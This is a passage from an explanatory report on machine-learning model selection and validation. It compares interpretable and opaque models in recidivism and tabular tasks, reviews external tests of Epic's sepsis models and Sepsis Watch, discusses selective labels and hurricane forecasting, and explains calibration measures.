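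*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using data from Broward County and from Kentucky to predict six types of crime over both six months and two years. Black-box models did not do significantly better than interpretable ones on any of these twelve problems. Several interpretable models also beat COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, a published score that many American courts use.

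The rule list had an advantage over COMPAS because it was trained on Broward defendants and COMPAS was not. A different formula, with only two inputs, had matched COMPAS, and equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that nobody had tested the formula on an outside sample. equivant has a financial interest in COMPAS, but the objection is fair and also applies to the three-rule list.

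equivant also disputes the claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. According to the company, most of them assess what help a person needs, and the risk score has only six. This weakens Rudin's point that typing errors would spoil about 73 percent of forms, because many of those errors would not affect the risk score. In Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, the critics accept that the violent-risk score depends on at most 26 of the 137. The two sides are probably counting different things, because a single input to the score can be a subscale built from a dozen answers. With 26 items and the same 1 percent error rate, the chance of at least one relevant mistake is 1 − 0.99^26, or about 23 percent. With the three facts in the rule list it is about 3 percent. A short public formula is no complete protection, though. The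 Public Safety Assessment has nine factors, and Angelino and colleagues note that officials have miscalculated it in serious criminal cases.

The stronger complaint about COMPAS is that outsiders can't check whether it works as described. The formula in its guide makes risk fall in a straight line with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. Under the guide's formula, those scores would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve that dropped steeply until about age 22 and was nearly flat after 48. A well-known analysis of racial bias in COMPAS had assumed the straight line. The company answered that the formula had been an informal description. The reconstruction rests on assumptions that only the company could confirm, which is part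 of the complaint.

Rudin and colleagues value the three-rule list because people can see what it computes and criticise it. They do not recommend that courts use it, or that courts base any decision only on age and criminal history.

### Whether a good simple model is likely to exist

The recidivism results would be less surprising if there were a general reason to expect them. Rudin's reason is the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model, within some chosen family, whose error is nearly as low as the best:

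error of the model ≤ lowest error + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that somebody has to choose. If the best model is wrong 33 percent of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 34 percent of the time.

Her reply to Breiman, that some simple model usually predicts noisy data nearly as well as the best model does, relies on this set. She argues that if the good models are varied enough, some of them probably resemble simple functions, and those simple functions will then be accurate too. The models have to be varied because anyone can make endless near-copies of a neural network by nudging its weights slightly. The copies would all belong to the set, and none would be readable. Any set will also include a simple model if ε is large enough, so a buyer who accepts the argument still has to decide how many extra mistakes count as "nearly as accurate".

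*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the good rule lists for a data set, where the original finds only one. This is useful to a court that would prefer a list that doesn't use sex as a predictor. The method can't confirm Rudin's argument by itself, because it finds only rule lists. Confirming the argument would require simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best opaque ones in many fields.

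In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) propose a network called XNNTab and compare both kinds of model on seven public data sets. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number and are averaged here over the possible answers. A perfect score is 1. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Task | Cases | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
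|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income level | 48,842 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| Customer leaves bank | 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| Forest cover type | 581,012 | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Phase of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| Car rating | 1,728 | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

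Credit risk fits Rudin's account well, since no model predicts it accurately and logistic regression scores within 0.015 of XGBoost. Forest cover fits as the opposite case. The inputs nearly determine the answer, there are over half a million cases, and the better of the two simple models is about 0.1 behind. Gestures fit less easily, because the best score is low but the decision tree is still 0.19 behind. A low best score may reflect a complicated pattern rather than noise, so it doesn't prove that a simple model will do.

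The table also shows that the loss depends heavily on which readable model is used. For customers leaving a bank, logistic regression loses 0.149 and a decision tree only 0.015. Someone who tried only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that a readable model had to be much less accurate.

### How large the gap is now

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* offers the broadest guidance on which interpretable model to try. It compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Nine of the methods predicted numbers and seven chose between two classes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, did best at predicting numbers. The classification methods had no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a data set did little to predict which method would win, so a careful user has to try several. The study mainly compared interpretable methods with one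 another, so it doesn't show how far the best of them trails an opaque model.

Most direct comparisons come from people introducing a new method, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns that this can unintentionally bias the results. The most demanding comparisons include *tabular foundation models*, which are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table with known outcomes, such a network can predict the outcomes for further rows without new training.

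*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares one such model, TabICLv2, with interpretable and conventional methods on four collections of data sets. CatBoost is another boosted-tree program, and TICL³ is the paper's own method. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Collection (data sets) | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
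|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.0 |

The EBM is at most 2 percentage points less accurate than boosted trees, and on one collection it is very slightly more accurate. It is 1.4 to 5.1 points less accurate than the foundation model, which means 14 to 51 more mistakes per 1,000 cases. The claim that readable models match opaque ones on tabular data was therefore easier to defend when boosted trees were the strongest alternative. The recidivism studies date from that time and would need repeating with the newer models. Eisenberg and colleagues limited every method to 1,600 training cases, so their figures are weak evidence of how the methods would compare at a bank with a million records.

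The gap is wider when the task is to predict a number. Across 119 such data sets, the EBM's typical error was about 25 percent larger than TabICLv2's and 12 percent larger than CatBoost's. EBMs are among the best interpretable methods for these tasks, so switching to another is unlikely to close the gap.

### Hybrids that are only partly readable

Several new methods come much closer to the accuracy of opaque models, but they keep an opaque part. In TICL³, the foundation model selects up to 400 past cases that resemble the new one. The program then fits a weighted sum of the inputs, using all the past cases and adjusting for the similar ones. The weights give the exact score for each class, and accuracy is only 0.3 to 1.6 points below that of TabICLv2. But every new case gets its own formula, and the formula does not show why the foundation model chose those similar cases. Eisenberg and colleagues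 point out that an input with a weight of zero may still have influenced the choice.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) introduces KernelICL, a method that makes each prediction a weighted average of past outcomes. If the past borrowers who repaid carry 70 percent of the total weight, the predicted chance of repayment is 70 percent. On 55 data sets, KernelICL reached 82.8 to 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 83.1 to 83.3 percent for TabICL, the foundation model it adapts.

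The most accurate versions of KernelICL lose almost no accuracy, but they spread their weight over too many past cases for a person to inspect. They use the equivalent of nearly 29 percent of the training cases, which is about 2,900 borrowers in a dataset of 10,000. When the method used only the five nearest cases, accuracy fell to 81.3 percent. A loan officer can look through five files, so the realistic loss in accuracy is around 2 points. Even then, an opaque network determines which borrowers count as near. In the later tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, with different settings, KernelICL was 0.5 to 4.7 points behind TabICLv2.

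XNNTab has a similar weakness. It splits the inner workings of a neural network into many separate features and predicts from a weighted sum of them. A second program then looks for a short rule to describe the cases that activate each feature. The model is within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven tasks in the table above, and 0.064 behind on forest cover. The weighted sum is exact, but the rules only approximate the features. One rule in the income data covered only 24 percent of the cases it was meant to describe. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are added afterwards and that some features have none. An average prediction also involves 19 active features for credit risk and 115 for forest cover, and few people would call a sum of 115 partly described features readable.

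### Images and text

A rule about a single pixel in a photograph is meaningless to a reader, so designers need another readable form. Rudin's main example works much like the mammogram network that Barnett and colleagues built. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers each resemble a stored example, with the weighted similarities determining the answer. She reports that such networks were roughly as accurate as the black boxes they came from, which shows that adding the comparison step need not reduce accuracy much. Her evidence is from the late 2010s and doesn't show that these networks match the strongest image models. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but the similarity scores come from layers that nobody can interpret.

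Converting text into a readable table loses even more information. The spam data consist of 57 measures, mostly counts of words and characters, and on these logistic regression scores 0.036 lower than XGBoost. But the table omits word order, so neither model can use it. "The scan showed cancer, not infection" and "The scan showed infection, not cancer" contain exactly the same words, so no model that only counts words can tell them apart, though a network that takes whole sentences as input can. For scans and free text, a hospital should expect a simple readable model to be much less accurate unless people first turn the material into meaningful measurements.

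### Measuring the gap for a particular decision

The gap in accuracy between interpretable and black-box models is usually negligible when a modest number of meaningful inputs predict a noisy outcome, as with rearrest and some credit data. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model she helped build won a prize. Large gaps are more likely when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, when there is enough data to learn those combinations, or when the inputs are raw images or text.

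These are only tendencies, and averages over hundreds of data sets aren't enough to decide a single purchase. Someone needs to fit an EBM, a sparse tree or rule list, and a strong opaque model to the same records, then test them all on the same new cases. Losing 2 points of accuracy may be acceptable for a bail score that a lawyer can check, but too much for a scan that nobody will look at again.

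Comparing models on a fixed dataset may still underrate the interpretable one. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models, then finding and correcting errors and false assumptions in the records, produced much larger gains. An organisation gets this benefit only if it has people who will examine the models.

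### What a readable form does not give

London worried that readers would mistake a model's associations for causes, and Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS models are not causal and that nobody should use them to make policy. The Broward lists are a milder example of the problem than the asthma rule. One list uses sex and another leaves it out, yet they predict about equally well. Someone who saw only the first might conclude that being male drives rearrest, and someone who saw only the second might conclude that sex doesn't matter, but the data support neither conclusion. When many models fit equally well, the explanation a reader draws from one of them depends partly on which one the program happened to return.

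A readable model also may not work well in a new place. Wang and colleagues found that models built in Florida tended to do worse in Kentucky, and vice versa, even though the task was the same. Populations also change over time. They cite a marked shift in the ages of people in New York's records, and age is one of the main inputs in most recidivism models. They recommend training a separate model for each place and updating it regularly. Short models make updating easier because officials can see what changed between versions, but each new version still needs testing on the people it will be used on.

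## Validating the model where it will be used

A seller's accuracy figures describe patients at other hospitals. To find out how a model will do on its own wards, a hospital has to test it there. For an alarm, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write down which patients the alarm covers, who will receive it and what they will do about it. Then define the outcome, including the moment it begins.
2. Run the model on patients from a later period than its training data, and report each site separately. Ideally it runs silently at first, with the scores stored where staff can't see them.
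3. Choose a threshold that suits the number of alarms staff can answer and the harm of a missed case. Use one set of records to choose it and another to test it.
4. Count how many alarms staff must answer for each true case, and how early the true alarms come.
5. Compare the alarms with what staff already notice without them.
6. Keep testing after the model goes live.

### Epic's first sepsis model

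Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, so hospitals want a warning. In 2018 Epic, the company behind the Deterioration Index, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

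Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other measures follow from those counts:

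cases caught = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients for each case found, and they would still have missed two cases in three.

The model looks worse when compared with current practice, because doctors were already treating many of these patients. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60 percent of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. An alert might have helped those 183, but the model issued 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each of them.

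The gap came from how Epic defined sepsis, not from a miscalculation. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way predicts which cases doctors will recognise as sepsis, and when. Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning hospitals do before they switch the model on, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different alert threshold would have changed the number of alerts, but not the AUROC.

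The model was a penalised logistic regression, a simple type of model in which the fitting program deliberately keeps the weights small. People could have read it, but Epic kept the formula secret, so the hospitals that bought it gained nothing from its simplicity. Publishing the formula might have helped. A doctor who saw that antibiotics were among the inputs could have asked what use a warning is once someone has prescribed the treatment. Finding out how much the scores depended on such inputs would still have required a test.

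### Warnings that arrive after the doctor has acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran that test on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They kept the model and threshold fixed and changed only which predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
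| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, counted as signs of treatment. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Since 4.9 percent of all stays involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 5 percent is about what staff would get by picking patients at random.

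The scores had apparently risen because doctors were already worried, but that explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Less data is available early in a stay, and sepsis is hard to predict from it. A seller could have truthfully quoted an AUROC of 0.87, and a buyer who didn't ask when the predictions were made would have learned almost nothing about early warning.

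### More hospitals and a second version

Michigan might have been an unusually hard place to test the model. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other conditions.

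A wider review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), pooled external tests of several Epic models. It covered 22 studies, 34 sites and 2.3 million patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The sepsis model averaged 0.65, and the best model, the Deterioration Index, averaged 0.79. Every average was below the figure Epic had reported. Epic answered that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. This is a fair point about sepsis, because Epic had by then replaced its regression model with a quite different one.

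Version 2 came out in 2022. Like eCART, it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

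| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per true case | about 8 | about 4 | 4 | 5 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7 to 14 percent. Version 2 still had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Of the two, version 2 is the better choice for a hospital, even though it is harder to interpret. However, the comparison doesn't show that the improvement required trees. Version 1 was a regression with fixed weights that nobody had retrained, so some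 of the improvement may come from local data and a better definition of the outcome.

The thresholds are the most practical reason to test locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, possibly far fewer. Even though MetroHealth had the best AUROC, a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

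On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they dropped patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60 percent of the remaining cases, which is about 42 percent of all cases, because it had no usable score for the patients who were dropped.

### Which cases, which patients, which unit

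Researchers and agencies define sepsis in several ways, and a model's measured performance depends on the definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a group of Massachusetts hospitals, and scored the same predictions against three definitions. Of 198,494 visits, 5,832 counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, and the AUROC was 0.89. Under SEP-1, which American hospitals use for quality reporting, 2,366 visits counted and the AUROC was 0.94. Under a definition designed for public health surveillance, 3,881 visits counted and the AUROC was 0.85.

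Although the model therefore appears to do best under SEP-1, a smaller share of its alarms were correct under that definition, which fewer patients meet. At the thresholds the researchers chose to balance missed cases against false alarms, 6.8 percent of alarms were correct under SEP-1, compared with 11.4 percent under Sepsis-3. A hospital that wants to improve its quality scores and one that wants to find every patient with a dangerous infection could correctly draw different conclusions from these results.

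The choice of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the visits were to emergency departments by people who went home without being admitted, and only 0.3 percent of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily score someone with a sprained ankle lower than someone in septic shock. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. The relevant figure is 0.75 if the alarm is for admitted patients.

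A model's measured performance also depends on whether evaluators count patients or individual predictions. Edelson and colleagues had already found that eCART's sensitivity fell sharply when they counted scores instead of stays. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the same comparison for version 2 on 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

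The usual patient-level method favours the model. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours beforehand, so false alarms from earlier in the stay are not counted. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the entire stay. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within about five hours, while those with it typically stayed nearly a week, so there was little time for a false alarm in patients without sepsis.

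An AUROC of 0.62 is probably low for a hospital that prepares well. Tufts used Epic's model without retraining it, and Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance hour by hour, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. In the four retrained systems, the AUROC by prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. But the workload was much the same, at 21 to 35 alerts for each true alert.

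Hospitals often try to reduce that workload by muting further alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early alert, which muted alerts that would have come closer to the event. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting switched on.

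### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in sequence as they arrive. Researchers at Duke University trained it on records from 2014 and 2015, and Duke's hospital has used it since 2018. It is at least as opaque as version 2 of the Epic model and far more opaque than version 1.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke's Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. The visits took place in 2020 and 2021 at community hospitals in another state, during a pandemic that began after Duke collected the training data. Without retraining, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, about as good as in Duke's own tests.

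This is a better result than the first Epic model achieved in any large test described above, and it counts against the idea that a complicated model must be fragile. But the comparison is not fair. Sepsis Watch's developers tested it themselves and included everyone who came to the emergency department, and the Massachusetts results show how much that inclusion can raise an AUROC. They also did not repeat Kamran and colleagues' check, so some of the correct predictions may have come after a doctor had already acted.

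False alarms also persisted. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that with thresholds set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 16 and 24 percent of alerts were correct, much like version 2 of the Epic model. At the largest of the four departments, a threshold of 0.1 would have produced 147 alerts a day, about 2 percent of them correct. A threshold of 0.6 would have produced 29 a day, 20 percent of them correct, and still caught 84 percent of cases. Valan and colleagues suggest that each hospital choose its threshold according to how many alerts its staff can answer, after a silent trial in which clinicians check whether the flagged patients are worth examining.

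### When the decision hides the outcome

In all these studies, researchers could find out more or less what happened to every patient, with one exception. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case, they recorded the patient as being without sepsis and counted a correct alarm as false.

In lending and bail the gap is much larger, because there are no outcomes for refused applicants or detained defendants. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

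Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 70 of the approved applicants (10 percent) default. The default rate among all the applicants could be anything from 7 percent, if all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, to 37 percent, if none would have. Testing on the 700, however extensive, will not narrow that range.

Loan officers may have known things that are not in the files, so it is not safe to fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar files. Perhaps the officers approved a few people with poor credit histories because those people had just signed a contract for a good job. If most of them repaid, a poor credit history looks less risky in the data than it is. A model trained on these loans will underestimate the risk, and a test on later loans approved in the same way will not reveal the mistake.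 Judges who see a defendant in court can create the same distortion.

The bank can still use these records to test a stricter policy, by counting how many of the 70 defaulters and how many good customers a new model would have refused. It can't use them to test a more lenient policy, because that would mean lending to people for whom it has no outcomes.

The bank could get those outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lends to 15 of the 300 and 6 default, its best estimate of the default rate for the whole group is 40 percent. With so few loans, though, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 68 percent. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the bank would make more bad loans.

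A court can hardly release defendants at random to test a bail score, but assigning them to judges by rotation may have a similar effect. A lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes become known. Comparing judges therefore gives a court some evidence about borderline cases, but none about defendants whom every judge detains. A validation report for a bail score should state that the test does not cover those defendants.

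### Testing after the model goes live

Once staff respond to alerts, the alerts begin to affect the data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because these are part of the definition of sepsis, they make the alert look correct. An alert may also lead to early treatment that prevents sepsis, and is then recorded as a false alarm. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that anyone retraining the model must allow for this feedback.

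This problem has partial remedies. Wong, Otles and colleagues left out patients whose doctors could have received live alerts. The researchers in the four health systems could not do that, because version 2 was already in use. Instead, they checked whether the recorded rate of sepsis had changed after version 2 was introduced, and it hadn't. They also kept version 1 running silently to compare the two. But only a randomised trial can show what would have happened without any alerts.

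The choice of what to monitor depends on how quickly the information arrives. A hospital can see within a day if the number of alerts doubles or a laboratory value stops reaching the model. Sensitivity takes longer, and in a small hospital it takes much longer. If a model catches 60 percent of cases and the hospital has 20 cases a month, it will catch 12 in an average month, with a standard deviation of

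√(20 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2.

A month in which the model catches only 8 cases could easily be bad luck. Over a year with 240 cases, the standard deviation of the measured sensitivity is about 3 percentage points, so a lasting fall from 60 to 40 percent would be clear. By then the model would have missed about 48 more patients than the hospital expected. Dutta and colleagues calculated performance every week across their nine hospitals and found no drift during the study, but few hospitals have that many cases.

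### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts are easier to validate than the predictions lenders and courts use. Forecasters can see where a storm went whatever they predicted, usually within days, and the forecast doesn't change its path. Every model can also be scored on the same storms as its rivals and the official forecast.

Since 2025, the best hurricane forecasts have come from Google DeepMind's neural network, which learned from past weather. Traditional models instead calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere. On average, the network's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. But nobody can explain an individual forecast. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says,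 "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," and adds that the same is true when they get one wrong.

The US National Hurricane Center adopted DeepMind's model in stages, similar to the procedure for a hospital alarm. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) describes how the center and its partners tested AI models before the center used them for any operational decision. Forecasters then consulted them alongside the older models during the 2025 season. In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts its staff rely on.

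The scoring also compares forecasts with a "no-skill" forecast, based only on how the storm is moving now and how past storms usually behaved, and with current practice, the center's own official forecast. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that for storm tracks in the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model came first and the official forecast second. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, found that DeepMind's model also led the other computer models on storm strength (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025).

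When many models are compared, one might perform best by luck. A second season tests the winner on storms that weren't used to pick it. Lowry wrote in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by September 2026 DeepMind's model was again more accurate than the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In October the center based its forecasts for Hurricane Isaias largely on the model. Conventional models had first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane.

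That was one storm, and Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, had warned after the 2025 season against judging any model on a single storm. Successive forecasts for the same hurricane tend to go wrong together, so even a full season provides fewer independent tests than forecasts. Franklin found that the model's performance varied from storm to storm. Individual models can also "wildly flip" from one run to the next, according to Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division. Forecasters can't tell from a good record over two seasons whether the model will get the current storm wrong, so the center still compares its forecast with those of the physics-based models before issuing a warning.

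## Checking whether the predicted probabilities are right

The AUROC figures for the sepsis models measure only how well each model ranks patients. A doctor deciding whether to treat one patient also needs the predicted probability to be right, and a model can rank patients correctly even when its probabilities are far off.

Ghawami (2026), in *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, found errors of this kind in three neural networks that predict cancer survival from tumour images and genetic data. Ghawami trained them on records of 1,004 breast cancer patients, split the patients into five parts, and tested each network on each part. The survival probabilities failed 12 of the 15 tests, even after a correction for running multiple tests. A conventional regression narrowly passed. In two of the networks, patients with a predicted survival chance of 40 to 70 percent survived more often than predicted,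 so doctors who relied on these predictions might have treated them too aggressively. Researchers often miss such errors because they don't check calibration. In a survey of recent survival studies that Ghawami cites, ranking measures appeared ten times as often as calibration measures.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that treating someone who doesn't need it costs 1 unit of harm and treating someone who does need it gains 9. If p is the probability that the patient needs treatment, the expected gain from treating is

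9p − 1 × (1 − p) = 10p − 1,

which is positive when p is above 10 percent. In general, with cost C and gain G, the threshold is C / (C + G). The calculation also works in reverse. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20 percent or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

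The same ratio puts caught cases and false alarms on one scale, called net benefit:

net benefit = true alarms / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 10 percent, nine false alarms cancel one true alarm. Per 1,000 admissions at Yale, eCART's 35 true and 94 false alarms are then worth 35 − 94/9, or about 25 cases caught with no false alarms at all. NEWS comes to about 19, and an alarm for every patient to −60. A hospital that thought false alarms cheaper or dearer would get different totals from the same counts.

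The threshold rule assumes that the probabilities are right. A model might predict a 10 percent chance of disease for 800 patients, of whom 5 percent have it, and 60 percent for another 200, of whom 50 percent have it. If a needed treatment gains 11 instead of 9 and an unneeded one loses 1, the threshold is 1/12, or about 8 percent, and a doctor who trusts the model treats everyone. Treating the 800 helps 40 people and needlessly burdens 760, a net loss of 320 (40 × 11 − 760 = −320). The error for the other 200 is twice as large but does no harm here, because 50 and 60 percent are both far above the threshold.

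### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows such errors by grouping cases into bands by predicted probability and plotting the share of cases in which the event happened against each band's average prediction. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. The model above gives two points, one with a prediction of 10 percent and an observed rate of 5 percent, and the other with a prediction of 60 percent and an observed rate of 50 percent. Both are below the diagonal, so the model overestimates risk.

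Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between prediction and outcome, with each band weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = 0.8 × |0.10 − 0.05| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.06.

The measured error can depend on where the bands begin and end. Suppose a model predicts a 42 percent probability for one group of cases and 48 percent for another group of the same size. In the first group, 32 percent turn out positive, and in the second, 58 percent do. Separate bands for the two groups give an error of 0.10. A single band from 40 to 50 percent gives an error of zero, because the two errors cancel.

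The Brier score can be calculated without grouping predictions into bands. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and predicting 50 percent every time scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. But the score also depends on how well the predictions tell cases apart, so a poor score doesn't show whether calibration is the problem.

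The table compares the original model with a repaired version, which predicts risks of 5 and 50 percent, and with a forecast that gives all 1,000 patients their average risk of 14 percent.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10% or 60% | 0.06 | 0.092 | 0.80 |
| Repaired: 5% or 50% | 0 | 0.088 | 0.80 |
| 14% for everyone | 0 | 0.120 | 0.50 |

A forecast that gives every patient the average rate is perfectly calibrated but useless, since it gives a doctor no reason to treat one patient rather than another. Such a forecast can still rank first in a badly designed comparison. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 prediction methods, and the one that gave every case the average rate had the best average rank on an index related to ECE. A buyer should therefore ask for both a calibration measure and a ranking measure, along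 with the reliability diagram around the threshold that staff will use.

### Repairing the probabilities

A hospital can often correct the probabilities without retraining the model. It compares the predictions with the outcomes for cases not used in training, then fits a rule that converts each raw probability into a corrected one.

Platt scaling uses a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. A common version works on log-odds:

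log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b,

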